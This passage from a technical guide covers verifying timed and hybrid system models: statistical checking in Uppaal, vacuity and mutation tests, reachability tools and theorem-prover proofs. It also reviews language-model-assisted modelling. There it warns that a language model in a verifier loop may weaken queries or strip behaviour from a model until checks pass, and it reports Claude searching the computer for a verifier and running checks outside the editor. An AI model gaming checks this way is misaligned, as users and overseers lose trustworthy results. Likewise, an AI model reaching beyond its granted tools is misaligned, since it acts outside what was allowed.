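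The interval also shows how imprecise an estimate based on a few failures is. For the transmission schedule that failed in 3 of 2,000 runs, the 99% Clopper–Pearson interval goes from about 0.02% to 0.55%, so its upper end is more than 30 times its lower end. If the true failure probability is the observed 0.15%, there is a 64% chance that 300 runs will produce no failure.

Even so, a statistical estimate can reveal an error in an argument. For another of these schedules, the language model had reasoned that one in 64 combinations of clock offsets, or 1.6%, would miss the deadline. The statistical engine gave an interval from 2.7% to 3.8%. An exhaustive check of each combination then found a second failing case, which made the correct value 2 in 64, or 3.1%. Three other statistical results in the same study were wrong because the version of the model written for simulation had faults. These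 errors came to light because the results disagreed with exhaustive verdicts or predictions. In one case, an edge with a random rate and a guard on a clock never fired.

A 95% interval misses the true value in up to one case in twenty. The study produced about 60 estimates, so one should expect up to three of their intervals to miss the true value. The same effect undermines the common practice of adjusting a controller and repeating the test until a series happens to pass. The stated confidence holds only if the size and purpose of the series were fixed beforehand.

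### Ten thousand clean runs

The most common result for a good controller is no failure at all. The upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval is then easy to compute. If each run fails with probability p, then n clean runs have probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.005, half of the 1% that a two-sided 99% interval leaves over, gives

$$p = 1 - 0.005^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 200}{n} \approx \frac{5.3}{n}.$$

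Suppose a player for the bouncing ball keeps the ball bouncing in all of 10,000 simulated runs of 120 s each. Then, with 99% confidence, the probability of losing the ball within 120 s is below 0.053%. This bound does not cover longer runs.

We can infer almost nothing from this result about 1,000 hours of play, which contain 30,000 stretches of 120 s. The 10,000 runs add up to only 333 hours of simulated play, and they are compatible with a failure probability of 0.053% per stretch, or one lost ball every 63 hours on average. If each stretch failed independently with that probability, there would be about 16 failures in 1,000 hours on average, and the chance of no failures would be about one in eight million. The true failure probability may be far smaller, or zero.

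Showing with the same confidence that the probability of any failure in 1,000 hours is below 1% would take about 15.8 million clean runs of 120 s, or 60 years of simulated time. It would also take 60 years with 530 clean runs of 1,000 hours each, but these longer runs avoid the assumption that every 120 s of operation starts afresh, with the ball at rest between 7 and 10 m. If a failure needs ten minutes to build up, because a clock drifts or a buffer slowly fills, no number of 120 s runs will show it. An exhaustive proof of an `A[]` property avoids this problem because it covers runs of any length.

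A run can also end before a mistake shows. If the player hits the ball at exactly 4 m, one weak bounce can be enough to make the ball impossible to save, but even with the weakest possible bounces it takes about 10 s to come to rest. A run in which the player makes this mistake at 115 s therefore still counts as clean. Catching the mistake would require knowing the states from which the ball can no longer be saved.

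## Building a model and testing that it says what was meant

An exhaustive proof and ten thousand runs without a violation are both results about the model only. Uppaal still reports success if the modeller left out the behaviour that causes the problem, or wrote a query that nothing in the model could violate. Modellers can guard against this by building the model carefully and checking a few extra queries afterwards.

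### From a sentence to a query

In *A First Introduction to Uppaal*, Vaandrager models a small workshop and encounters several typical mistakes along the way. Two workers share a hammer and a mallet. They do easy jobs by hand, hard jobs with the hammer, and all other jobs with either tool.

The first step is to write down the requirements in ordinary words, such as "the workers never both use the hammer" or "ten jobs take at most T seconds", before drawing any automaton. Queries tend to change during debugging, and the original sentences are then the only thing to compare them with.

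The modeller must next decide what to leave out. Extra behaviour in the model, as in an over-approximation, can cause false alarms but does not invalidate a proof of safety, whereas a model that omits something the real system can do may "prove" false claims. In the workshop model, picking up a job takes no time. A real worker needs both hands for it and can't reach for a tool at the same moment, so the worst-case times from this model are probably too short. Vaandrager states this simplification and accepts it to keep the model small.

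The modeller then writes the templates one at a time, spending a few minutes in the simulator after each. Vaandrager's first version contained only the workers, and the simulator showed both of them hammering at once because the model did not represent the hammer. He added channels for picking up and putting down tools, but the model deadlocked because no automaton had the other half of the synchronisation. Adding templates for the hammer and the mallet solved both problems. After that, `A[] not deadlock` held and `E<> (Jobber1.work_hard && Jobber2.work_hard)` failed, as it should.

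A modeller can also predict how many states a small model should have. Each worker has eight locations and each tool two, which makes 256 combinations. The workers' locations determine those of the tools, so at most 64 combinations can occur. Five of these would have both workers holding the same tool, which leaves 59. The command-line verifier, `verifyta`, prints the number of states when run with the option `-u`. Any number other than 59 would mean that either the model or the modeller's understanding of it is wrong.

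### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

Once Vaandrager adds durations and a belt that delivers ten jobs, the slowest possible schedule takes 126 seconds. He finds this by trying different values of T in the query `A[] now >= T imply (Belt.end && Jobber1.begin && Jobber2.begin)`, where `now` is a clock that the model never resets. The query holds for T = 127 and fails for T = 126.

Suppose, however, that he had stopped the workers from idling by marking `begin`, the location where they wait for the next job, as urgent. Time would then stop as soon as a worker came back to `begin` and found the belt empty. The clock `now` could never pass 126, so the query with 127 would still hold, but only because its left-hand side would never be true. It would hold even with the other worker stuck in the middle of a job. `A[] not deadlock` would not reveal the mistake, because it also fails in the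 correct model, where nothing is left to do after ten jobs.

This is called *vacuous* satisfaction. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) gives a general definition, under which a property holds vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with anything and the property would still hold. The paper also reports that, in the experience of IBM's verification group in Haifa, vacuous passes "always point to a real problem", either in the design or in the description of what it should do.

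Replacing q with `false` in a query of the form `A[] (p imply q)` gives `A[] not p`. If that also holds, q played no part in the original result. In practice, one runs `E<> p` and expects it to succeed. Replacing p with `true` instead gives `A[] q`. If that holds, the condition p was unnecessary, which is usually harmless but often a surprise. The `E<> p` check also works for queries of the form `p --> q`.

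A query can hold trivially even without a left-hand side that is never true. For example, a model of Fischer's protocol satisfies mutual exclusion if no process can ever enter its critical section. A modeller should therefore write an `E<>` query for every location the system is meant to visit.

*LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (Vasa, Sarjoughian and Yellig, 2026) describes a phone model drafted by a language model. Uppaal found no deadlock in it, but found that the phone could never search for service, become ready or take a call. After an automatic correction, Uppaal could reach every phase, but the model still lacked the transition back from searching when there is no service and the one from an active call back to ready. An expert found these gaps by comparing the model with a hand-made one, so passing the deadlock and reachability checks does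 not show that a model is complete.

A statistical estimate of how often a requirement holds can include runs that satisfy it only vacuously. For example, if every request must get an answer within 10 seconds, a simulated run without any request counts as a success. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) detects such runs by testing each one against a changed requirement, "no request ever occurs". Reports of a success rate for this kind of requirement should also give the share of runs that contained a request.

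Some of these checks run automatically. Onis (2018), in *Does your model make sense?*, presented UrPal, a tool that checks Uppaal models for common errors. Uppaal's *Online Documentation* lists it as a plugin.

### Breaking the model on purpose

Vacuity tests change the query, while *mutation* usually changes the model. The modeller inserts a small fault and expects a property that held before to fail. If it still holds, either the fault is harmless or the property is too weak to detect it. *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* treats the two techniques as essentially the same, since both repeat the verification on an altered input.

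The useful faults to introduce into a timed automaton are small. *Effortless Fault Localisation* (2018), a paper on testing with Ecdar (a tool related to Uppaal), introduces them by redirecting an edge to another location, moving its starting point, replacing its action or changing one comparison operator in a guard. A modeller can also delete a reset or an invariant by hand, or change a constant by one.

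Fischer's protocol works with the condition x > k, where k is the time constant, but breaks if the condition is changed to x ≥ k. Dolog and colleagues had a language model make this change, and Uppaal took 0.007 seconds to find a six-step trace in which two processes are in the critical section together. Random simulation would hardly ever find this error, because it depends on x being exactly equal to k.

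The other fault removed the invariant x ≤ k from `req`. The language model predicted that this would break mutual exclusion too, but it didn't, because the guard on the edge out of `req` imposes the same bound. A process that stays in `req` longer than k can no longer write, so the system can deadlock and requests no longer always reach `wait`. The mutual exclusion property was sound, and the experiment corrected the mistaken belief that it depends on the invariant.

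Mutation is also useful when a property fails and the trace is hard to read. For one failed property, *Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024) reports a Uppaal counterexample of 35 transitions. The paper proposes looking instead for a slightly altered property that the model does satisfy. If a response within 10 seconds fails but a response within 12 holds, some timing is probably off by two seconds.

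Neither technique can show that the requirement was right, because a property may detect every inserted fault and still differ from what the user needed.

### A language model at the editor

People have tried to automate the writing of templates, queries and mutants, partly because doing it by hand is slow. Yalcinkaya and Gol (2019) generated Uppaal models and queries from descriptions in a fixed, structured form of English. UPPAAi, which Dolog and colleagues presented in October 2026, accepts ordinary conversation. It gives a language model functions for reading and editing templates, declarations and queries, starting the verifier and fetching its results. The language model proposes models and queries in response to the user's requests, but only Uppaal's verification results count as evidence.

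The study used Anthropic's Claude, connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between language models and other programs. It covers seven cases with one session each:

| Case | Starting point | Prompts | Tool calls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer's protocol | Existing model | 11 | 50 | Protocol explained to a newcomer, with mutants |
| Conveyor belt | Existing model | 4 | 59 | Bug found and fixed |
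| Lane changes | Existing model | 12 | 56 | Two bugs found and fixed |
| COVID-19 epidemic | Claude's general knowledge | 6 | 51 | Three kinds of model with consistent results |
| ATM network | Claude's general knowledge | 10 | 70 | Model with deadlines, by an engineer new to timed automata |
| Storm-water pond | User's requirements | 12 | 39 | Learned controller for the outlet |
| Network schedules | A published paper | 8 | 13 | 29 configurations analysed |

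The low number of calls for the network schedules leaves out about 115 checks that Claude ran outside the editor, after searching the computer for the command-line verifier. This was efficient, but it also shows how much access such an assistant has when it runs locally. The chat window built into UPPAAi restricts the language model to Uppaal's own functions.

#### The belt with one timer

In the conveyor belt model, a sensor detects each box at position 9, and a piston can push it off between positions 81 and 90. Boxes move one unit of distance per unit of time and are at least 10 units apart. When the sensor detects a black box, the controller resets a clock x, then fires the piston at x = 75, when the box is at position 84.

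With one black box this works. If a second one follows 10 units behind, it resets x before the piston has fired. The piston then fires when the first box is at position 94, out of reach, and only the second box comes off. Claude isolated the fault with two reachability queries. The first box could not get to the end of the belt while the second was still at its start, but it could get there in a run in which the piston removed the second. (Dolog and colleagues write in their evaluation that Claude explained the bug from the trace, but according to their own session figures it never requested one.)

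The repair gives each black box its own timer. Claude argued that eight timers are enough for any number of boxes. A timer runs for 75 time units and black boxes arrive at least 10 units apart, so no more than eight timers can be running at once. The argument is convincing, but Uppaal did not prove it. Claude then tested whether the checks would detect too few timers. The properties failed again with one timer for three black boxes and with four timers for five. In these variants a red box could also come off the belt, and nobody explained why.

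The user wanted all black boxes removed and all red ones to reach the end. The query "eventually every box is sorted" failed only because the model permits idling, so the final query was "whenever the system is in deadlock, every box is sorted". A model that never deadlocks would satisfy this vacuously, so it is also necessary to check that the intended final state is reachable. Dolog and colleagues made that check for the variants they analysed.

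#### Two clock models, two verdicts

For the network schedules, Claude predicted that one of the 64 combinations of clock offsets would fail, but two did. It had overlooked a switch that ran late, with a latency of 49 against a deadline of 48.

An error like this is easy to correct once the verifier has found it. The choice of clock model mattered more. If each device has one offset for all its events, the schedule tolerates offsets of up to 2 time units. If every event may shift independently, Uppaal reports violations even when the clocks are perfect. Both results are correct for their models. The right model depends on the network's hardware, and in this session the user had specified the offsets per device.

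#### A pond that was safe because it was empty

The pond had to stay between 1.0 and 2.5 m deep, with no overflow and as high an average level as possible. Every 30 minutes the controller sets the outlet to closed, one third, two thirds or fully open. Dolog and colleagues compared the learned controller with random choices over 24 simulated hours:

| Outlet capacity | Controller | Average level | Probability of overflow | Probability of falling below 1.0 m |
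|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m³/min | Random | 0.47 m | 6.4 ± 4.0% | not checked |
| 60 m³/min | Learned | 1.08 m | 3.6 ± 3.4% | 94% |
| 120 m³/min | Random | 0.22 m | at most 5% | not checked |
| 120 m³/min | Learned | 1.32 m | 5.5 ± 3.9% | 58% |

Random control is about as good as the learned controller at avoiding overflow, but it does this by leaving the pond almost empty. This is the quantitative version of a protocol that is safe because no process ever enters the critical section. The remedy in both cases is to check the safety property and also measure whether the system does its job.

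The intervals are too wide to rank the controllers by overflow. Dolog and colleagues report 1,000 runs, but with that many, an estimate of 5.5% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The overflow intervals look more like the result of 100 to 150 runs.

The larger outlet was a change to the plant. With the smaller one, the learned controller kept the water close to the minimum because the heaviest rain brought in 180 m³/min, three times what the open outlet could carry away. No controller could have prevented overflow. Doubling the outlet cut the severity of overflow to a fifth but did not measurably reduce its probability. This finding is valuable for designing a new pond, but the second half of the table does not apply to an existing pond with the smaller outlet. The rain was also invented. Claude's scenarios had 34 to 108 mm a day, compared with about 2 mm in Denmark,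 and Claude described them as stress tests.

### What seven sessions can support

Dolog and colleagues warn that part of the difficulty shifts from checking a model to knowing whether it is valid. A language model can choose the wrong abstraction, write a vacuous property, or weaken a query until it passes. In UPPAAi the language model writes both the specification and the model that has to satisfy it, whereas in most other work that couples language models with provers, a person supplies the specification. Dolog and colleagues recommend trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken variant of the model. The belt session shows that this is practical, since the whole session took 17 minutes.

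This protects against vacuous properties and, to some extent, against weakened ones. It does not check the choice between two clock models, or whether the modelled rain ever falls in Denmark. Those issues were found because a person asked or because Claude volunteered the information.

The study shows that such sessions can succeed, as with the lane-change model that the group had failed to repair. Uppaal also caught confident wrong predictions in two of the four cases described in detail. But the evidence is not enough to estimate a success rate, because the same people built the tool, chose the cases and judged the sessions, and nobody repeated a session to see how much the results vary. Even if the seven cases had been a random sample of modelling tasks and all had counted as successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend down to 59%. Dolog and colleagues describe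 their conclusions as judgements, not measurements, and plan to repeat sessions and test other language models.

### Measured success rates

Few studies measure how well language models write timed automata. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviews 34 peer-reviewed articles published up to April 2026. Only seven cover generating models for a model checker, and none of those targets Uppaal. Across the 34 articles, language models are generally good at syntax but weak on meaning.

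Vasa and colleagues had eight language models each draft state diagrams for 14 systems, then translated the results into Uppaal by hand. Of the 112 diagrams, 19 could deadlock and 17 had unreachable phases. The researchers then added a correction loop that compares the draft with a list of expected behaviours and sends the mismatches back to the language model. This reduced the number of diagrams that could deadlock to 11 and the number with unreachable phases to 4. Even with the loop, the best draft for the phone system met only five of nine expected behaviours.

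The figures for TLA+, a widely used specification language without built-in clocks, are much lower. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications with four prompting methods. The highest parse rate was 26.6%, and the highest pass rate in the model checker was 8.6%. In their companion experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5, by now an old model, wrote 26 specifications that parsed, seven of which passed. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), which has language models translate Python programs into TLA+, adds a stricter measure. It compares the states of each generated model with those of a reference model, so a specification that runs but describes something else scores badly.

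These numbers are consistent with the seven sessions, because there Claude could run the verifier as often as it liked and the users could object. Feedback from a verifier seems to matter a great deal. *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, 2025) describes a system that uses counterexamples to repair its models. According to Newcomb and Ochoa, many of the system's first drafts compiled but violated some of the requirements until they were repaired.

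In such a loop, the easiest way to make a failing `A[]` query pass is to remove behaviour from the model, and checking only for a pass does not prevent this. The `E<>` queries for intended behaviour should therefore be part of the test from the start, and the language model should not be able to change them. For hardware, *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) builds mutation into the loop. It inserts faults into the circuit and sends any that the generated properties miss back to the language model, so that it can strengthen the properties.

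Newcomb and Ochoa summarise an experiment by Wu and Lee, who had GPT-4 propose properties for Uppaal models. Giving it more context did not always produce better properties. Wu and Lee recommend that developers write their own list first and then use the language model to look for what they missed. Developers then also have an independent list to compare with the language model's.

### Judging someone else's model

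Vaandrager ends his introduction with seven criteria for a good model, among them a clear object, a clear purpose, traceability, truthfulness and simplicity. Together with the tests above, they give a list of things to ask for before relying on a verdict:

1. A sentence that says which system the model describes, and another that says which question it should answer.
2. The requirements in the user's words, next to the final queries. If a query changed during the work, find out why.
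3. A source for every constant, whether a data sheet, a measurement or a guess.
4. The list of simplifications. For each one, work out whether it adds behaviour or removes it. Removed behaviour undermines proofs of safety.
5. A successful `E<>` query for every location that matters and for the left-hand side of every implication.
6. An explanation for every deadlock, including the harmless ones at the end of a job.
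7. At least one deliberately broken variant for each property, with the trace that shows the failure. Try one more yourself, such as changing > to ≥ in the guard that seems most important.
8. The engine behind each result, and the exact version of the model that it checked. This matters most when some checks ran outside the editor.
9. One number that you can work out by hand, such as a shortest time or a count of states, to compare with Uppaal's.
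10. For a controller, a measure of how well it does its job, next to the measure of safety.
11. Any observation that nobody has explained, like the red box that came off the belt.

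## Verifying a hybrid model by reachable sets or by proof

The bouncing ball's height and velocity follow differential equations, so Uppaal's exhaustive engine cannot prove any property of it, but two other kinds of tool can. A reachability tool computes a set that contains all trajectories up to a time limit and checks whether that set overlaps the unsafe states. A theorem prover uses logical rules to derive the property from the equations, without computing any trajectory.

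### Specifying the model

Both approaches start from a hybrid automaton or an equivalent program. *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata* (Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli, 2011) combines the guard and resets of an edge into one *jump relation* between the values before and after the jump. Without a player, the ball's automaton needs only one location. The ball still starts at rest between 7 and 10 m and follows the same equations in the air. The invariant is p ≥ 0, and the jump is possible if p = 0 and v ≤ 0. The jump changes v to −βv for some β between 0.85 and 0.97.

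The invariant forces the bounce, because a falling ball at p = 0 has no other way to continue. The tool covers every β in the interval, so the result doesn't depend on the distribution of β.

The user then adds the unsafe states and, for a reachability tool, a time limit. Many tools can read models in the file format of SpaceEx. Any simplification has to err in the right direction. Althoff, Carraro and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a spacecraft that must stay below 0.055 m/s while it docks. This limit is a circle in the plane of the two velocity components, and the tools replace it with an octagon inside the circle. They may shrink the permitted set and enlarge the reachable set, but never the reverse. (The original limit was 0.05 m/s, but a counterexample showed that the spacecraft could not meet it.)

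### Moving a set through time

A reachability tool repeats the following steps:

1. Take a set of states in some location and enclose everything that can happen to it during a short time step δ.
2. Remove the part that violates the invariant, and compare the rest with the unsafe states.
3. Intersect the enclosure with each guard, apply the jump to the intersection, and save the result for later.
4. Continue from the set at the end of the step until the time limit. Then take one of the saved sets and start again.

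With δ = 0.1 s, the ball's initial set moves to heights between 6.951 and 9.951 m and a velocity of −0.981 m/s. The enclosure must also cover the states in between. Straight lines from each starting state to its end state nearly cover them, but the true path is a parabola that lies up to 9.81·δ²/8, or 1.2 cm, above the line, so the tool enlarges the set by this amount. A step of 0.01 s reduces the enlargement to 0.12 mm but requires ten times as many sets.

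The choice of set matters more than the step size. The simplest choice is a *box*, a separate interval for each variable. A *zonotope* is defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point obtained by multiplying each generator by its own number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. Under a linear differential equation, each step multiplies the centre and the generators by the same matrix, so a zonotope stays a zonotope. Uncertain inputs add generators at every step, so the tool occasionally has to merge some of them, which enlarges the set.

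A *support function* describes a set by how far it extends in each direction. To check that the ball stays below 10 m, a tool needs to evaluate the function only in the upward direction. This saves much computation in systems with thousands of variables if the requirement concerns only a few of them.

### Where the ball's reachable set goes wrong

The ball first lands at 11.72 to 14.01 m/s and rebounds at 9.96 to 13.59 m/s. If it is not hit, its second landing speed equals its rebound speed, so it lies in the same range.

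A box gives a much wider range, even with infinitely short steps. The slowest ball lands 2.03 s after the bounce. At that moment, the fastest ball is still 7.4 m up and falling at 6.3 m/s. The box stores heights and velocities separately, so it also contains a ball at height 0 falling at 6.3 m/s. Later, when the fastest ball lands, the box still contains the velocity that the slowest one would have had without the ground. The error then grows from one landing to the next:

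| Landing | True speeds | Speeds according to boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.7 to 14.0 m/s | 11.7 to 14.0 m/s |
| Second | 10.0 to 13.6 m/s | 6.3 to 17.2 m/s |
| Third | 8.5 to 13.2 m/s | 0 to 28.0 m/s |

By the third landing, the box includes a ball that has stopped, so the safety check fails. It also includes a ball that lands as fast as if it had fallen from 40 m. Both are artefacts, since every real ball lands at 8.5 m/s or more. A failed check therefore means only that the enclosure overlaps the unsafe states.

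Simulation can show that the danger is real by finding an actual trajectory into the unsafe set. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) describes a method in CORA that also computes an under-approximation, which contains only reachable states. If this set overlaps the unsafe states, the system is proved unsafe. The other tools in the paper's comparison only tested whether verification failed, which is much easier than proving a system unsafe.

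The usual remedy for a false alarm is to split the set. If the tool divides the velocities after the first bounce into four equal ranges and follows each one separately, boxes give 9.1 to 14.5 m/s for the second landing, but the computation takes four times as much work. A zonotope gives an even tighter range, because the possible states just before the landing form a sloping line in the plane of p and v, which one generator describes exactly. The only remaining overestimate comes from enlarging the set for each time step.

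Boxes can still be good enough elsewhere. *Verse* (2026) presents a tool that uses boxes and solved all six benchmarks in its comparison with CORA and JuliaReach.

### Taylor models

If the equations are nonlinear, the image of a zonotope is generally curved. A *Taylor model* encloses this curved set using a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) work through a small example with the equation x' = x², a start value z between 1 and 1.25, and a time step of 1/8.

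The tool first proposes the polynomial z + z²t and guesses that the error lies between −0.125 and 0.125. It then inserts the polynomial plus any such error into the right-hand side of the equation and integrates. The result is the same polynomial plus

$$z^3t^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}z^4t^3 + t\,J, \qquad J = [-0.375,\ 0.391].$$

For all permitted z and t, these extra terms lie between −0.047 and 0.082, which is inside the guessed interval. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution lies within the guessed error of the polynomial. If the extra terms had fallen outside the interval, the tool would have had to enlarge the guess or shorten the step. The polynomial never differs from the exact solution by more than 0.037, so the interval is valid but wider than necessary.

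### The tools and what they handle

| Tool | Dynamics | Sets | ARCH-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHAVer | Fixed bounds on the rates | Polyhedra | Absent |
| SpaceEx | Linear | Support functions | Absent, but its file format remains in use |
| Flow\* | Nonlinear | Taylor models | Absent |
| CORA | Linear, nonlinear, differential-algebraic | Zonotopes, Taylor models and others | Took part |
| JuliaReach | Linear, nonlinear | Zonotopes, support functions, Taylor models | Took part |

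The class of systems PHAVer handles includes the water tank, whose rates have fixed bounds. Benerecetti and colleagues note that, for such systems, the set of states reachable in a limited number of jumps can be computed exactly, even though the general reachability problem is undecidable.

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers run their tools on agreed benchmarks without a ranking. PHAVer last appears in *ARCH-COMP 22 PCDB Results* (Bu, 2022), and SpaceEx in *ARCH-COMP20 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Johnson, 2020). Flow\* was already absent from the 2021 edition, according to Geretti (2021). ARCH-COMP therefore offers no current measurements for these tools, though they may still be useful.

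#### Linear systems

In 2026 only CORA and JuliaReach entered the linear category. The largest system they solved has 125,000 variables and describes how heat spreads through a block. CORA took about 20 minutes, and JuliaReach took 53 minutes on a discrete-time version, which covers only the states at the end of each time step. Neither tool solved the version with a million variables.

The organisers generate the random benchmarks on the server, so developers cannot adjust their tools' settings in advance. Althoff and colleagues consider this category the best indication of how a tool performs for ordinary users. CORA solved all six benchmarks, including one with 5,000 variables in 27 s. JuliaReach solved none of the three with 500 or more variables.

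Jumps can slow verification more than extra dimensions do. A model of a car brake has only four variables and a clock, but it jumps 1,001 times in a tenth of a second, once for each sample its digital controller takes. CORA needed 23 s and JuliaReach 0.1 s, partly because JuliaReach has a special method for jumps that depend only on a clock. The player in the ball model, who acts every 0.1 s, also causes jumps of this kind. In the spacecraft model, the time at which the crew aborts the docking is uncertain. When the abort could come at any time in the first four hours, CORA took four minutes and JuliaReach found no proof.

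#### Nonlinear systems

Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, cover six tools and seven nonlinear benchmarks. The Laub–Loomis model, which describes enzyme activity with seven variables, shows how sensitive the tools are to the size of the initial set. Each variable starts within W of a given value, and the tools compute the reachable set up to time 20:

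| Tool | Time, W = 0.01 | Time, W = 0.1 | Final width of x₄, W = 0.01 | Final width of x₄, W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 s | 299 s | 0.004 | 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 s | 248 s | 0.004 | 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 s | 1,820 s | 0.01 | 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s | 0.9 s | 0.003 | 0.031 |

A correct enclosure is at least as wide as the true reachable set. If CORA's enclosure, with a width of 0.060, is correct, DynIbex's final set is at least 34 times too wide in this variable, even though DynIbex split the initial set into 64 parts. On two coupled oscillators, CORA had to split the initial set into 13 parts and insert artificial guards to keep the reachable set from growing too large. This took 571 s in total, compared with 0.4 s for JuliaReach.

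Such comparisons can hide differences in what each tool verified. In one benchmark, a car with a feedback controller follows a planned path under disturbances. JuliaReach verified the closed loop in 32 s, CORA in 152 s and DynIbex in 573 s. But JuliaReach cannot handle disturbances that change over time, so for that tool each disturbance was modelled as an unknown constant. Its result is therefore weaker, because a changing disturbance can cause behaviour that no constant one would.

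The 2026 benchmarks also include a chemical reaction for which the tools had to show that the sum of three concentrations x, y and z stays almost constant up to time 40. The reaction has very fast and very slow parts, so the reachability tools needed between 25 s and 107 minutes, depending on the tool and the reaction rates. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, took 0.2 s for all three sets of rates together. It added up the equations:

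$$(-\alpha x + \beta yz) + (\alpha x - \beta yz - \gamma y^2) + \gamma y^2 = 0.$$

The derivative of the sum is zero, so the sum stays exactly constant for all time and for any rates. The reachability tools compute ranges for the individual concentrations, which the proof does not give.

### Proving the ball's height limit

KeYmaera X uses *differential dynamic logic*, which extends ordinary logic with statements about hybrid programs. The formula [α]P means that P holds after every possible run of the program α. The ball without a player can be written as follows, where H is the starting height:

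```
Definitions
  Real H;
End.
ProgramVariables
  Real p;  Real v;  Real b;
End.
Problem
  H >= 0 & p = H & v = 0
  ->
  [{ { p' = v, v' = -9.81 & p >= 0 }
     { ?(p = 0 & v <= 0);
       b := *;  ?(0.85 <= b & b <= 0.97);
       v := -b*v;
       ++ ?true; }
   }* @invariant(p >= 0 & 9.81*p + v^2/2 <= 9.81*H)
  ] p <= H
End.
```

The condition after `&` in the differential equations serves as the automaton's invariant. A question mark introduces a test, `b := *` gives b an arbitrary value, `++` is a choice between two branches, and the star after the closing brace repeats the loop any number of times. The claim is that the ball never rises above H.

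The annotation `@invariant` marks a *loop invariant*, a statement that the prover must show to be true at the start and after every repetition of the loop. Unlike an invariant in Uppaal, it does not remove any states from the model.

The obvious first attempt is to show that p ≤ H can never become false because p never increases. It fails, because the derivative of p is v, which is positive whenever the ball is rising. The proof needs a quantity that does not go up and down with the ball. The ball's energy per kilogram is suitable:

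$$E = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

In flight, its derivative is

$$E' = 9.81\,p' + v\,v' = 9.81\,v - 9.81\,v = 0.$$

At a bounce, p is 0 and v² is multiplied by β², which lies between 0.72 and 0.94, so E falls. E starts at 9.81H and therefore never exceeds that value. Since v²/2 cannot be negative, p ≤ H.

The step that uses the derivative is called the *differential invariant* rule. Under this rule, E stays at or below a bound if it starts there and E' ≤ 0 wherever the equations apply. A second rule, the *differential cut*, lets the prover use a fact it has already proved as an assumption in the rest of the proof. Here the prover first proves the energy bound and then derives the height limit from it.

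The proof covers any starting height and any number of bounces. It also rules out some of the artefacts in the box computation, because a ball that starts at 10 m or lower cannot land faster than 14.01 m/s. It doesn't rule out the stopped ball, since the energy has no lower bound above zero.

#### When a ball can no longer be saved

The energy also helps with the original safety property, that a player keeps the ball bouncing. A hit has an effect only at 4 m or higher, where E is at least 9.81 · 4 = 39.24. Once E drops below 39.24, the ball can no longer reach 4 m, so no hit can add energy. Every bounce removes at least 6% of the remaining energy, so the ball is then certain to stop.

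A ball that the player hits at 4 m leaves with E = 39.24 + 4²/2 = 47.24. It is lost if β² < 39.24/47.24, or β < 0.911, which holds for about half of the possible values of β. A simulation that checks E < 39.24 would report the loss at the first bounce, many bounces before the ball comes to rest. The test doesn't find every lost ball, because a ball with more energy may still be impossible to save in the worst case.

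### How far automatic proof goes

Checking the energy argument is easy for a machine, but finding E in the first place may not be. Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the following numbers for KeYmaera X:

| Benchmarks | Total | Proved automatically | Proved with a script written by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small design examples | 61 | 50 | 60 |
| Nonlinear differential equations | 141 | 85 | 101 |
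| Case studies, such as train control | 8 | 5 | 8 |

In 2025, KeYmaera X proved 59 of the 141 nonlinear examples automatically. HHLPy, a related prover in which the user supplies the invariants, proved 103 of them. Its developers had not found suitable invariants for most of the others.

The second difficulty is arithmetic. After the logical rules have dealt with the differential equations, KeYmaera X passes the remaining polynomial inequalities to external solvers such as Z3 or Wolfram Engine, which become slow as the number of variables grows. One benchmark models a power grid after a brief fault with 15 differential and 27 algebraic equations. KeYmaera X could not be applied to it, while CORA computed its reachable set in five minutes.

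### Barrier certificates

The energy argument is an example of a more general method. A *barrier certificate* is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in all initial states.
- B > 0 in all unsafe states.
- B never increases, either along the flow or at a jump.

A run that starts with B ≤ 0 can then never reach an unsafe state. For the ball and the requirement p ≤ 10, the function B = 9.81p + v²/2 − 98.1 meets all three conditions.

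Programs such as PRoTECT, a new entrant in 2026, can search for such a function. PRoTECT assumes that B is a polynomial and looks for coefficients that make the required expressions sums of squares, which cannot be negative. It found certificates for all three versions of the Laub–Loomis model in 4.4 s each. These certificates hold for unlimited time, whereas the reachability tools stopped at time 20. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, because a certificate of higher degree or another form might exist.

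#### Certificates from neural networks

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) uses a neural network as the function B. A *proof rule* gives the conditions that B must meet to prove the property. Training adjusts the network until it meets these conditions at a sample of states. An SMT solver then searches the whole state space for a state that violates a condition. Such a solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic has a solution. If it finds a violating state, training can continue with that state added to the sample. If it proves that none exists, the network is a valid certificate.

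The guarantee comes from the solver and the proof rule. Training only produces a candidate certificate, so the guarantee does not depend on training being reliable or covering every state. The solver needs the model's equations because testing a certificate on random samples, even a million of them, can only estimate whether its conditions hold everywhere.

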